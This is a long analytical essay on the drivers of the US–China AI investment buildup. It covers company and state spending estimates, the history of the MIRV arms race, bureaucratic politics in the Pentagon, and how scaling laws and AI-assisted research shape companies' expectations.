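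ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, belongs in the same group as Alibaba and Tencent but publishes no accounts. The analyst Pei Pei guesses in 虎嗅网's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026) that ByteDance's spending is at least on the scale of Tencent's, which was about RMB 53 billion in the second quarter. If ByteDance spends RMB 50 billion a quarter and the others keep up their average pace, the four Chinese companies will spend about $95 billion in 2026, though nearly a third of that total is based on the guess about ByteDance.

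Private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI companies in 2025, a twenty-third of the American total, but the state fills part of the gap. It does this mainly through government guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries and also try to earn a return. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds invested $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies.

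The national chip fund is a separate central-government investment vehicle. Its third phase, registered in May 2024, has capital of RMB 344 billion (about $52 billion) for the whole chip industry, including AI chips.

Local computing projects are harder to count. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, puts the local share of Chinese government support for industry at 80 per cent, but that covers every industry. China's National Data Administration said that direct investment in eight national computing hubs had passed RMB 43.5 billion by mid-2024 and had stimulated more than RMB 200 billion in total investment. It did not separate public money from company money. Al Majalla mentions reports that the government was preparing a five-year programme worth $295 billion for AI and data centres, an average of $59 billion a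 year. So far this is only a plan, and Al Majalla's account of it is second-hand.

China publishes no budget for military AI. The best-known outside estimate is several years old. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) concluded from procurement records that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on military AI. Those records would not include secret contracts.

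| Who decides | Amount | Year | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | |
| Four largest cloud and data-centre companies | $416 billion; $720–740 billion expected for 2026 | 2025 | Platformonomics; Fitzgerald | All capital expenditure, including finance leases |
| Private investors | $285.9 billion | 2025 | Stanford HAI | Private financing of AI companies |
| Civilian agencies | $1.60 billion | Fiscal 2025 | NITRD | Research mainly about AI |
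| Federal buyers | Over $7 billion | 2026 | Al Majalla | AI contracts, possibly including military ones |
| Pentagon | Over $74 billion requested; about $25 billion the year before | Fiscal 2027 | ExecutiveGov | Drones, autonomy, logistics and counter-drone systems |
| **China** | | | | |
| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | About RMB 320 billion ($49 billion) | January–September 2026 | Calculated from 金融界 and 金融界 | All capital expenditure, without Baidu's third quarter |
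| ByteDance | About RMB 50 billion a quarter | 2026 | 虎嗅网 | An analyst's guess |
| Private investors | $12.4 billion | 2025 | Stanford HAI | Private financing of AI companies |
| Guidance funds | $184 billion in total | 2000–2023 | Stanford HAI | Estimated state-backed investment in AI companies |
| National chip fund, third phase | RMB 344 billion in total | 2024 | Company registration | Registered capital for all kinds of chips |
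| Computing programme | $295 billion over five years | Reported 2026 | Al Majalla | A plan for AI and data centres |
| Armed forces | Over $1.6 billion a year | 2021 | Fedasiuk and colleagues | AI contracts in public records |

### The government's share

Adding up the rows of the table would count some dollars twice. An investor gives money to OpenAI, OpenAI rents computing power from a cloud company, and the cloud company buys servers, so the same dollars can appear as both private investment and capital expenditure. The overlap is considerable. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025, according to figures in the AI Index, and most of what such companies spend on computing is rent. The shares below therefore count only the companies' capital expenditure as private spending. Including private investment would make the government's share in the United States even smaller.

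The American government paid $2.4 billion of about $418 billion in 2025, or 0.6 per cent, under a narrow definition that counts only federal research mainly about AI. A broad definition for 2026 includes the $2.8 billion research request, the $7 billion in contracts and about $25 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. The total is about $35 billion, compared with $730 billion from the four companies, a share of under 5 per cent.

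The share would rise to about 8 per cent if Congress approved the whole drone request for 2027 and the companies spent the trillion dollars that Fitzgerald thinks likely that year. If only half of the companies' spending were for AI, the share would be about 14 per cent.

For China, a narrow definition counts only what guidance funds put into AI companies. Averaged over 24 years, that is $7.7 billion a year, or 7 to 8 per cent when set against company spending of $95 billion. But guidance funds were rare before the mid-2010s, and if they invested nearly all the money in the last ten years of the period, the average for those years would be about $18 billion a year.

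Under a broad definition, government spending is that higher figure plus a fifth of the reported computing programme, a tenth of the chip fund and the estimate for the armed forces. This comes to about $84 billion a year, or nearly half of the total. The calculation combines old averages with future plans and may count some of the money twice. It also leaves out the ordinary investment of state-owned telecom operators, which own many Chinese data centres and could reasonably count as either government or business.

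On the broad definitions, the two governments would each spend about $84 billion a year. The American money would go mainly to drones and the Chinese money mainly to data centres and AI companies. The governments' shares of national AI spending differ so much because American companies outspend Chinese ones roughly eight to one in 2026 and expect to spend even more in 2027.

### What the company figures hide

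Capital expenditure includes much that is not for AI. Amazon spent almost $40 billion of its $134.7 billion in 2025 on its retail business, for things like warehouses and trucks, and Google's servers also run its search engine and YouTube. The companies do not disclose what portion goes to AI, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Pei Pei's figure of 80 per cent or more for Alibaba and Tencent is a judgement. Separating AI spending from the rest may be impossible even with full access to the accounts, because advertising and video recommendation now use the same kinds of chips as chatbots.

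Analysts also disagree about what counts as capital expenditure. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg total of $359 billion for the same four American companies in 2025, $57 billion less than Fitzgerald's. That gap is 24 times the federal budget for research mainly about AI. Finance leases, long leases that accountants treat much like purchases, probably explain most of the gap. Microsoft acquired $29 billion of equipment this way in 2025, which many tallies leave out.

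The AI Index puts Google's capital expenditure in 2025 at more than $150 billion, but Fitzgerald puts it at $91.5 billion. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because Fitzgerald also reports that Google's forecast of $175–185 billion for 2026 was double its 2025 spending.

A change in accounting can also look like a change in plans. In mid-2026 Microsoft cut its capital expenditure forecast for the year from $190 billion to $175 billion because it had moved some data centres to a type of lease that does not count as capital expenditure. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) points out that overall spending was unchanged. An analyst who saw only the headline figure might have concluded that Microsoft was scaling back and searched for an event to explain it. Meta has kept most of the cost of a $27 billion data-centre project in Louisiana off its books by owning only a fifth of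 it and agreeing to rent the buildings.

Rising prices make the buildup look faster than it is. Alibaba spent RMB 67.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and it attributed the 75 per cent increase partly to higher prices for chip components and the timing of purchases. Because of the higher prices, its computing capacity must have grown more slowly than its spending. Tencent's spending in the third quarter was more than six times that of a year earlier, but spending in the earlier quarter had been unusually low.

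The companies also build outside their home countries. Amazon plans to invest over $35 billion in India by 2030, and Microsoft has pledged $17.5 billion there. These sums count as American capital expenditure, although the data centres will not add computing capacity in the United States.

### Announced money and hidden support

Governments and companies both announce more than they spend. The Pentagon's request is an extreme case. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that it includes $54.6 billion for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had $225.9 million in 2026. Most of this money depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority (Breaking Defense, 2026). If that bill failed, most of the apparent increase in American spending on military autonomy would not happen.

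An announcement may also relabel money that agencies already have. The White House has promised $5 billion for AI in science. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports that the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal science funding is due to fall. Private announcements can also be imprecise about amounts. When OpenAI and its partners launched the Stargate data-centre project at the White House in January 2025, they gave a range of $100 billion to $500 billion.

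Chinese government guidance funds also tend to raise less than their targets. In *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021) counted 1,741 such funds in early 2020. Their combined target was RMB 11 trillion, but they had raised well under half of that, about RMB 4.8 trillion. A fund may also take years to invest the money it has raised, and because guidance funds invest in other funds, the same money can be counted twice. The $184 billion for AI companies is an estimate of money deployed, which avoids the worst of these problems, but it stops in 2023.

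The same caution applies to the national chip fund, because registered capital is money that shareholders have promised. The large state-owned banks that subscribed about a third of the fund's third phase had up to ten years to pay. A $138 billion state venture fund that China announced in March 2025 is supposed to run for 20 years and to raise much of its capital from local governments and companies. Dividing each total by the number of years it covers gives a more realistic picture of annual spending than the total alone.

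Other support never appears as AI spending. Suppose a state-owned bank lends RMB 10 billion for a data centre at an interest rate two percentage points below the market. The subsidy is about RMB 200 million in the first year. Counting the whole loan as government money overstates that year's support fiftyfold, while counting only spending in the government budget misses it entirely. Cheap land, discounted electricity and tax relief are also hard to measure, and nobody has a reliable total for either country. Such support probably adds more to the government's share in China, where the state owns the largest banks and all urban land, but many American states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax.

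### How much could be a direct response to a rival

A government can respond directly only with money it controls. In the United States, therefore, at most about 8 per cent of AI investment could be a direct government response to China, or about 14 per cent if half of the companies' spending is for something other than AI. The true figure must be lower. The National Institutes of Health would presumably fund medical AI even if China had none, and the official who presented the drone request justified it by the way drones are changing warfare, a lesson that comes at least as much from Ukraine as from China.

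The upper limit on the public share of Chinese AI investment could be anywhere from 7 per cent to nearly half, depending mostly on whether the reported computing programme is real and how much of its funding is public. That range is too wide for the accounts to show whether the Chinese buildup is mainly a government project.

Government policy can still influence private spending. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reports that ByteDance is spending a larger share of its budget on Chinese-made chips, partly to reduce its exposure to geopolitical risk and partly to heed a call from Beijing. The Chinese government may have changed what ByteDance buys without spending anything. American policy also affects private spending, through tax rules, permits for power plants and limits on which chips Nvidia may sell to China.

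State support can also hold private investment down. Subsidies draw many Chinese companies into the same industry, which cuts their profits, and CSIS finds that 34 per cent of supported industries get help for only one year. Investors who cannot tell how long the support will last demand a higher return or stay away. Chinese policy may therefore explain some of the gap between private investment of $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, so the Chinese figure is a poor measure of what investors there would do without state intervention.

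Executives may also worry about foreign competitors without any prompting from their government. Company accounts don't show whether a chip was bought to keep up with a foreign firm or a domestic one, so evidence about executives' motives has to come from other sources.

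## Technological momentum from one AI generation to the next

A company may buy new chips because its old ones can no longer run the latest models at a reasonable cost, even if it has no particular foreign or domestic competitor in mind. The technological-imperative explanation is that if each generation of a technology creates demand for the next in this way, a buildup can continue for years even when no rival does anything new.

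### How one generation leads to another

Technical progress lets engineers build better equipment than what is already in use. Permanent research teams then propose a specific system based on the advance. Buyers adopt it to keep their equipment state of the art, and their money lets the teams begin work on its successor.

In Buzan's view, states follow this process more than they direct it. Reppy (1990) applies this to arms control in *The Technological Imperative in Strategic Thought*, arguing that technical change keeps upsetting any stable balance that rivals reach, including nuclear deterrence.

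The research teams can suggest ideas as well as carry out orders. According to *How technology fuels the arms race*, ideas for American weapons tended to come from scientists and engineers in government and private laboratories, while the Soviet Union ran military research from the top and in great secrecy. Buyers may also adopt a technology before they have a clear use for it. According to an article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, the nuclear expert Jeffrey Lewis suggested that China adopted some technologies suited to attacking an enemy's nuclear forces while keeping its older strategy of retaliating against cities. Other specialists think China adopted them to get past American missile defences.

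Some progress is so gradual that nobody decides on it. The journalist Deborah Shapley, writing in *Science* in 1978, called this "technology creep". Engineers improved the guidance of American missiles one component at a time, and each change looked routine. Together the changes were a major strategic step, because they brought the missiles closer to being able to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos.

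The historian Thomas Hughes explained why large technical systems are hard to redirect once they have grown. Machines, capital and people with specialized skills give such a system mass, its goals give it direction, and its rate of growth resembles speed. Hughes's early example was the German chemical industry. Its engineers had mastered high-pressure chemistry to make ammonia, and after the First World War they looked for other uses for their skills, eventually making petrol from coal. The petrol cost far more than imported fuel. By 1933 IG Farben had invested so much in the process that it needed a guaranteed market, and the Nazi government provided one. The technology existed before its military customer. Hughes thought that such systems became harder to change with age, but not that they ran themselves.

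### Why the United States put several warheads on one missile

Early long-range missiles carried one warhead to one target. A MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) system adds a small manoeuvring stage, the "bus", which carries several warheads. After the main rocket burns out, the bus adjusts its speed and direction before releasing each warhead, so that they fall on different targets.

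The best-known study of the American MIRV programme is Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975). Greenwood found that five different parties invented MIRV in the same period, which suggests it was a fairly obvious next step. Engineers in the space programme were already building an upper stage, Transtage, that could release several satellites. But Greenwood denied that MIRV was "the inevitable result of the inexorable march of new technology", and thought that bureaucratic pressure and the choices of senior officials were also part of the explanation. Morgan (2000), in *Factors promoting weapons research in cold war America*, objects that Greenwood treated MIRV too much as a separate event. Morgan sees it as one product of a scientific community that always wanted to innovate and had ample money to do so after the shock of Sputnik in 1957. This account is better at explaining why officials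 had so many options than why they chose MIRV.

The physicist Herbert York, a former head of Pentagon research, made the strongest claim for technology in SIPRI's *The Origins of MIRV* (1973). York thought that several independent lines of development had led to MIRV, so if officials had blocked one, engineers would have used another, and the result at the start of the 1970s would have been about the same.

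Leitenberg replies in *The Origin of MIRV* that York conflates developing a weapon with deploying it. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union showed that it could eject a second vehicle from a satellite in orbit, which requires similar skill, but it did not deploy MIRVs until 1975. Leitenberg concludes, "Technology supplies the means, not the reasons." This seems right about deployment, but York's argument remains plausible for development, because stopping one laboratory would have left four others with the same idea.

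The armed services were less keen on MIRV than the domestic-structure explanation might suggest. The Joint Chiefs of Staff at first preferred a single large warhead. In a chapter for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, Brendan Green and Austin Long describe resistance in both services that would operate the missiles. Air force staff saw that more warheads per missile would weaken their case for more missiles, and turned to MIRV only when that case was hopeless. The Pentagon's civilian leaders also agreed to pay for a very large warhead that the air force wanted. Many naval officers feared that the new submarine missile, Poseidon, would take money from shipbuilding.

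The main push for MIRV came from the civilians around McNamara. The Joint Chiefs were pressing for a missile defence system and many more missiles, and McNamara wanted to refuse both. MIRV helped him argue against both, because it would let the existing number of missiles cover more targets and would show that missile defences were easy to overwhelm. This was also bureaucratic politics, but here a civilian office was using a new weapon to restrain the services.

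Soviet missile defences played a smaller part in the origin of MIRV than its public justification implied. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told Congress in 1968 that the idea came from target planning in 1961–62, when planners found they had more targets than missiles. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, testified the next year that work on MIRV was funded before the United States knew about the missile defences around Moscow. Both men were defending the programme, and a reason unrelated to Soviet defences would survive a treaty limiting them. But their account fits the dates of the early work.

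Technical opportunity therefore explains the timing of MIRV fairly well, and McNamara's disputes with the services explain much of its adoption. Soviet defences made it easier to justify. However, the United States had listed more targets than it had missiles to hit them, and those targets were mostly in the Soviet Union. Without the Soviet rivalry there would have been no such list, even if the latest Soviet move had little influence on the decision. Green and Long give the rivalry still more weight. They study the wider American effort to be able to destroy hardened targets such as missile silos, and conclude that strategic competition with the Soviet Union drove it and that domestic politics hindered it more often than it helped.

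The decision to continue had mixed causes as well. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the administration did not want to give up the only funded new strategic offensive programme while the Soviet missile force was growing quickly. This reason combines momentum, in the reluctance to give up a funded programme, with action-reaction, in the concern about Soviet growth. Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) notes that Nixon could not easily have defied the Pentagon over MIRV, but doubts that domestic politics was decisive, since he was willing to offend the same hawks over China and missile defence.

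### The same mechanism in AI

AI developers can forecast part of the benefit of their next system unusually well. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more computing power to train it. In simplified form:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the error, C is the computing power and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent. A second such cut takes another tenfold increase. The returns diminish steeply on this measure, but a small fall in error can accompany a large gain in what a model can do. The formula also lets engineers tell funders roughly what error to expect before building starts.

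Frontier models come out every few months (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025), much more often than new weapons do. Three versions of the American Minuteman missile entered service from 1962 to 1970, which was a fast pace for a weapon. Many customers can switch to a better model with little effort, so an AI company that skips a generation may lose them quickly.

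The chips also need replacing. Large technology companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, and in 2025 Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing fast. A company with $300 billion of servers that last five years must spend about $60 billion a year to replace them. New chips usually do more work per dollar, so this spending alone would increase the company's computing capacity.

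Long contracts then commit companies to generations of models that do not yet exist. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. The company can meet them comfortably only if its revenue keeps growing fast, which requires better models. It also had an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, so it has a good reason to sign longer ones.

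According to *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi 2010), William Walker's study of British nuclear reprocessing found that a large government project becomes more firmly locked in when its supporters' commitments are more permanent, especially when those commitments are contracts that are hard to break. The same point applies to AI companies, although they are private. A supplier that has borrowed money to build a data centre for Anthropic, for example, will resist any attempt to cancel.

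### What executives tell investors

Executives often explain the spending by citing customer demand and the danger of falling behind. In July 2024, two executives gave explanations that did not depend on China. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that roughly half of the company's cloud and AI spending went on long-lived assets such as data centres, and most of the rest on servers to meet customer demand.

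On Meta's earnings call in January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Mark Zuckerberg said America would benefit if the world's standard open-source AI were American. But he kept to a plan to spend $60–65 billion that year, which Meta had announced five days earlier, before DeepSeek alarmed the stock market.

A few calls cannot show how often executives mention China, and executives naturally talk to investors about profits and to politicians about national security. The calls do show that executives could justify very large sums to investors, whose money was at stake, without citing a foreign rival.

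Companies also watch one another closely. In a pitch deck that Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It is early to judge that prediction, but at the end of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all still had models close to the best available.

### AI that speeds up AI research

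The pitch deck's prediction is easier to believe if AI can do AI research. A company with a better model could then use it to build the next one faster, and a small lead might grow until no competitor could catch up. Amadori and colleagues describe this as a central belief among people who expect the first developer of superintelligence to dominate the rest.

The evidence that research has sped up differs between companies. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence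 could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check the estimate, but the redaction suggests that Anthropic takes its competitors seriously.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. The following month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

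The two companies measured different things, so both findings could be correct. A model might help a great deal with tasks that have a clear goal while people still limit the pace of the whole laboratory. Expected speedups may matter almost as much to the buildup as measured ones, because a company that expects AI to speed up its research has a reason to buy computing power now. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and in November 2026 the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones.

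### MacKenzie's objection

In *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that the steady gain in missile accuracy was neither natural nor inevitable. He accepts that technical change has momentum but denies that this momentum is inherent in the technology. On this view, a technical trajectory persists partly because engineers, managers and funders expect it to and invest accordingly.

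MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, shows how this works with supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry expected speeds to rise by a fairly definite amount, such as tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 therefore decided that it had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert told him to expect about a fourfold gain from better components, and he planned to get the remaining factor of 2.5 by running several processors at once. Each machine that reached such a target became more evidence for the trend.

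The forecast also limited how much speed designers aimed for. A faster design would have raised the cost and the risk of failure, and few customers would pay more than $20 million for a machine. Managers used the expected rate of progress to judge how much ambition was reasonable.

People may even sustain a trend they dislike. Some opponents of more accurate missiles thought that such missiles would make a government more likely to strike first. But they did not fight improvements in accuracy because they assumed that no treaty could stop them, and this inaction helped the improvements happen. Manufacturers have likewise mechanized their factories because they assumed that other firms would do so and drive them out of business. MacKenzie therefore compares a technical trajectory to other institutions, which last because people have an interest in them and plan on their survival.

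The navy's missiles provide some of the best evidence for this view. The office that developed Poseidon did not want the missile to be a weapon against missile silos. According to Green and Long, the office's head promised to double the accuracy of the previous missile, but only as a "goal", so that nobody could blame the office for missing it. For the next missile, Trident I, the Pentagon's civilian leaders disguised their demand for accuracy as a demand for range by asking that Trident I be as accurate at 4,000 nautical miles as Poseidon was at 2,000. They would not have needed to do this if accuracy had improved by itself. This also counts against Shapley's idea of creep, since senior officials knew what they were asking for.

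MacKenzie does not claim that belief alone can keep a trend going. Many confident forecasts fail, and the material world limits which trends people can sustain. He argues that calling a trend natural discourages people from asking who is paying for it and why. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a similar point from the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen. Technology may not drive history, they write, but "the fact that influential people believe that it does has real consequences".

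### Is AI scaling a self-fulfilling expectation?

The formula for AI scaling relates error to computing power. If it is correct, it would hold whether or not anyone built a larger model, so it is not self-fulfilling in MacKenzie's sense. It contains no dates and includes no prediction that anyone will pay for ten times more computing. Forecasts of how good AI will be next year are different, because they assume that somebody will. The trend METR found earlier, in which the length of task AI could complete doubled every seven months, belongs with these forecasts, as did the expected speed of supercomputers.

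A simple example shows how much the spending depends on expectations about competitors. Suppose a new model costs a company 10 more to build than its existing customers will pay for it. If a competitor builds one and the company does not, the company loses customers worth 30, so it will build whenever it expects the competitor to. If it builds alone, it wins new customers worth G.

When G is 5, a company that builds alone loses money. It is stable for both companies to build or for neither to build, because in each case both do what the other correctly expects. When G is 30, each company does better by building, regardless of what the other does, so a change in expectations about the competitor would not stop either from building.

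Supercomputer makers seem to have been closer to the first case, because a machine far ahead of the trend was risky and hard to sell. The Anthropic pitch deck describes the second, since a lead that nobody can close would be worth almost any price. If AI does speed up AI research, G rises, and the buildup depends less on what companies expect of one another. It would still depend on their expectation that a lead is worth so much, which nobody has fully tested. In either case, removing Chinese competitors would change an American company's decision only a little as long as another American company was close behind.

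### What would stop it

AI scaling would slow if extra computing power stopped producing models that customers would pay more for. It could also slow before that happened, because each step up in scale costs about ten times as much as the last and companies might run out of money, electricity or chips. The largest cloud companies already have much less spare cash than a year ago, so lenders and shareholders may lose confidence in scaling before engineers do. Because servers wear out or become obsolete within a few years, a company that stopped buying them would quickly lose much of its competitive position, whereas a missile can remain in service for decades.

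An expensive programme can end suddenly, as the American missile defence system Safeguard did. In 1969, when the Senate nearly refused to fund it, one opponent warned that its production line would create powerful pressure for expansion. The government went on to spend more than $30 billion, in 2010 dollars. The system became fully operational on 28 September 1975, Congress voted almost at once to shut it down, and it was out of service by February 1976. Spinardi points out that its supporters had never agreed on its purpose. Some wanted to protect American missiles from a Soviet attack, while others saw it as a first step towards defending cities.

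The Safeguard missile defense system had one buyer, the U.S. government, so Congress could end it. AI has several large investors and many paying customers, and none of them could stop the buildup alone. Contracts would also delay a stop, because a company that lost faith in scaling in 2027 would still owe money for computing power it had ordered in 2026, and would probably use that computing power to train another model.

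## Organizational interests inside the American government

Companies do most of the AI spending in the United States, but government spending goes through armed services, civilian offices and laboratories that compete with one another. The theory of bureaucratic politics explains government decisions as the outcome of that competition, while other theories assume that the government makes a single calculation of the national interest.

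### How organizations enlarge a budget

Graham Allison and Frederic Morris applied this theory to weapons in a 1975 article in the journal *Daedalus*. They objected to explanations that treat an arsenal as if one mind had designed it to counter a rival's. The services and their branches develop most weapons, and they settle much of the design before a president or defence secretary sees it. By then, senior officials can more easily trim or delay a weapon than ask whether the threat calls for a different one.

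Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, wrote in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) that the dominant group in each military service has a view of the service's main mission and of the people and equipment that mission needs. He called this the organization's "essence". For the air force of the 1950s, it was flying combat aircraft, above all bombers that could reach the Soviet Union. A service fights hardest for its essence and tends to neglect tasks outside it. It may also prefer a smaller budget that it controls to a larger one with conditions attached, so extra money does not always win its support for a new weapon.

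Services also watch each other's budgets. In most of the Eisenhower years the air force received nearly half of the defence budget, the navy a little over a quarter and the army somewhat less. Customary shares like these limit conflict between the services, but they discourage a service from giving up an old weapon, because another service might get the money. It is safer to propose a replacement at a similar price, which is one source of the steady growth in the budget equation of Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky.

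Competition between services can also produce two weapons for one job. In the mid-1950s the air force developed an intermediate-range missile, Thor, and the army developed its own, Jupiter. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 led the government to rush both into production, but only the rivalry between the services explains why there were two.

A new office has no customary share of the budget to defend. For the office to survive the next reorganization, its head has to show that its task is important and growing, and a dangerous foreign rival makes that easier.

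### The air force and the manned bomber

By 1960 the case for a new American bomber was weakening. Missiles could reach Soviet targets in about half an hour, and Soviet air defences could hit high-flying aircraft, as the loss of a U-2 spy plane showed that May. The air force still wanted the B-70, which would fly very high at three times the speed of sound. Eisenhower doubted the need for it, and in 1961 Kennedy and McNamara cut the programme back to a few test aircraft. The air force then proposed a new job for the plane, finding and attacking targets that had survived a missile strike. McNamara refused again, and the manufacturer built only two.

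The air force then studied another bomber, which became the B-1. Carter cancelled its production in 1977 and Reagan revived it in 1981. The B-2 and the B-21 followed. The Department of War requested $6.1 billion for the B-21 for fiscal year 2027, according to the *Overview* (2026) of its budget request.

Over sixty years, the air force changed its preferred way of getting past Soviet defences from height and speed to low flight and then to stealth, but it kept concluding that it needed a manned bomber, as a service committed to a mission would. That conclusion was not necessarily wrong, since a president can recall bombers and their crews can look for moving targets.

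The same commitment slowed the development of missiles. In the early 1950s air force leaders gave little money to Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, partly because nuclear warheads were heavy and guidance was poor. Lighter hydrogen bombs removed much of the difficulty, but the push to go faster came mainly from Trevor Gardner, a civilian official, and a committee of scientists under John von Neumann. In 1954 the air force gave the job to a new office in California, away from the officers who bought aircraft. Worry about Soviet missiles strengthened the case, and Eisenhower made Atlas a top national priority in 1955. The air force had resisted missiles until it had an organization devoted to them, but a few years later it was asking for far more than McNamara would buy.

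### From Project Maven to a drone command

Civilians at the top of the Pentagon started most of its AI organizations. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, set up Project Maven in April 2017 to help analysts search drone video in the campaign against Islamic State, because drones were collecting far more footage than people could watch. His memo setting up the project also mentioned the need to stay ahead of increasingly capable competitors.

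Work's successor, Patrick Shanahan, created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 to spread AI through the services. In its AI strategy of February 2019, the Pentagon justified this effort partly by pointing to Chinese and Russian investment in military AI. In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary under President Joe Biden, ordered the centre to be merged with other data and software offices to form the Chief Digital and AI Office. She did this mostly for administrative reasons, because several small offices had overlapping tasks.

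Replicator, which Hicks announced in August 2023, is the clearest case of action-reaction. She wanted thousands of cheap drones within two years to offset China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. The programme cost roughly $500 million a year, which is small for a response to America's main rival.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group later absorbed Replicator, and Pentagon leaders put the group under Special Operations Command, according to DroneXL (2026). *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered a single manager for unmanned systems in the summer of 2026. On 30 September he went further and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command.

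Hegseth justified the new command by pointing to changes in warfare. In *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) quotes him as saying that Ukraine had shown the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", more than for any one type of drone. This justification is closer to the technological imperative than to action-reaction, since the United States would be keeping up with a way of fighting that many armies now use.

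The Autonomous Warfare Command is acquiring what an organization needs to last. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that gives the Pentagon until 7 January to nominate a four-star commander. The command is to begin operating by October 2027, with some of the powers of a service. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that the services must also create career fields for robotics and that each will set up its own component of the command. Replicator's sponsor left office, but the new command will have officers whose promotions depend on drones, and a general to argue for them when the budget is drawn up.

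A simple theory of bureaucratic momentum does not easily explain so many reorganizations in nine years. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that Washington keeps changing how it manages military AI because private experts work best when the government leaves them alone, but the government also wants to control what they develop and who gets it. Fast technical change favours leaving them alone, and strong geopolitical competition favours control. The United States has therefore moved between working with companies, regulating them loosely or strictly, and building its own capacity. This theory gives geopolitical rivalry a larger role than bureaucratic politics does, but it explains how the state controls innovation, not how much it spends, and the budget for this work can keep growing while offices are created and closed.

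### The Pentagon's requests since 2020

The Pentagon has published headline totals for AI and autonomy in several budget requests, but it has changed what they cover.

| Fiscal year | AI | Autonomy | What the totals cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.93 billion | $3.7 billion | AI and machine learning; unmanned and autonomous systems |
| 2021 | $0.84 billion | $1.7 billion | Apparently a narrower definition of autonomy |
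| 2022 | $0.87 billion | No separate section | AI |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | No separate section | AI |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | No separate section | AI |
| 2026 | No total given at the budget briefing | $13.4 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems |
| 2027 | $58.5 billion | $54.0 billion | AI now includes joint command and control; both totals include multi-year money |

The 2026 figure shows how loose these categories are. At the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, a reporter asked for total AI spending and a comparison with 2025. An official answered with the $13.4 billion total for autonomy, which had its own section for the first time. Of that, $9.4 billion was for unmanned and remotely operated aircraft, many of which a person flies from the ground. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman,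 2025) shows how widely the money was scattered. Nobody had planned it as one programme, so part of the apparent rise since 2021 comes from adding up things the Pentagon was already buying.

The Pentagon's AI budget requests up to fiscal year 2025 look fairly routine, apart from a doubling between 2022 and 2024. The Pentagon published the 2024 request in March 2023, but officials had done most of the work on it before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the doubling was not a response to the commercial boom. The increase may reflect the growth of the new AI office or another change of definition.

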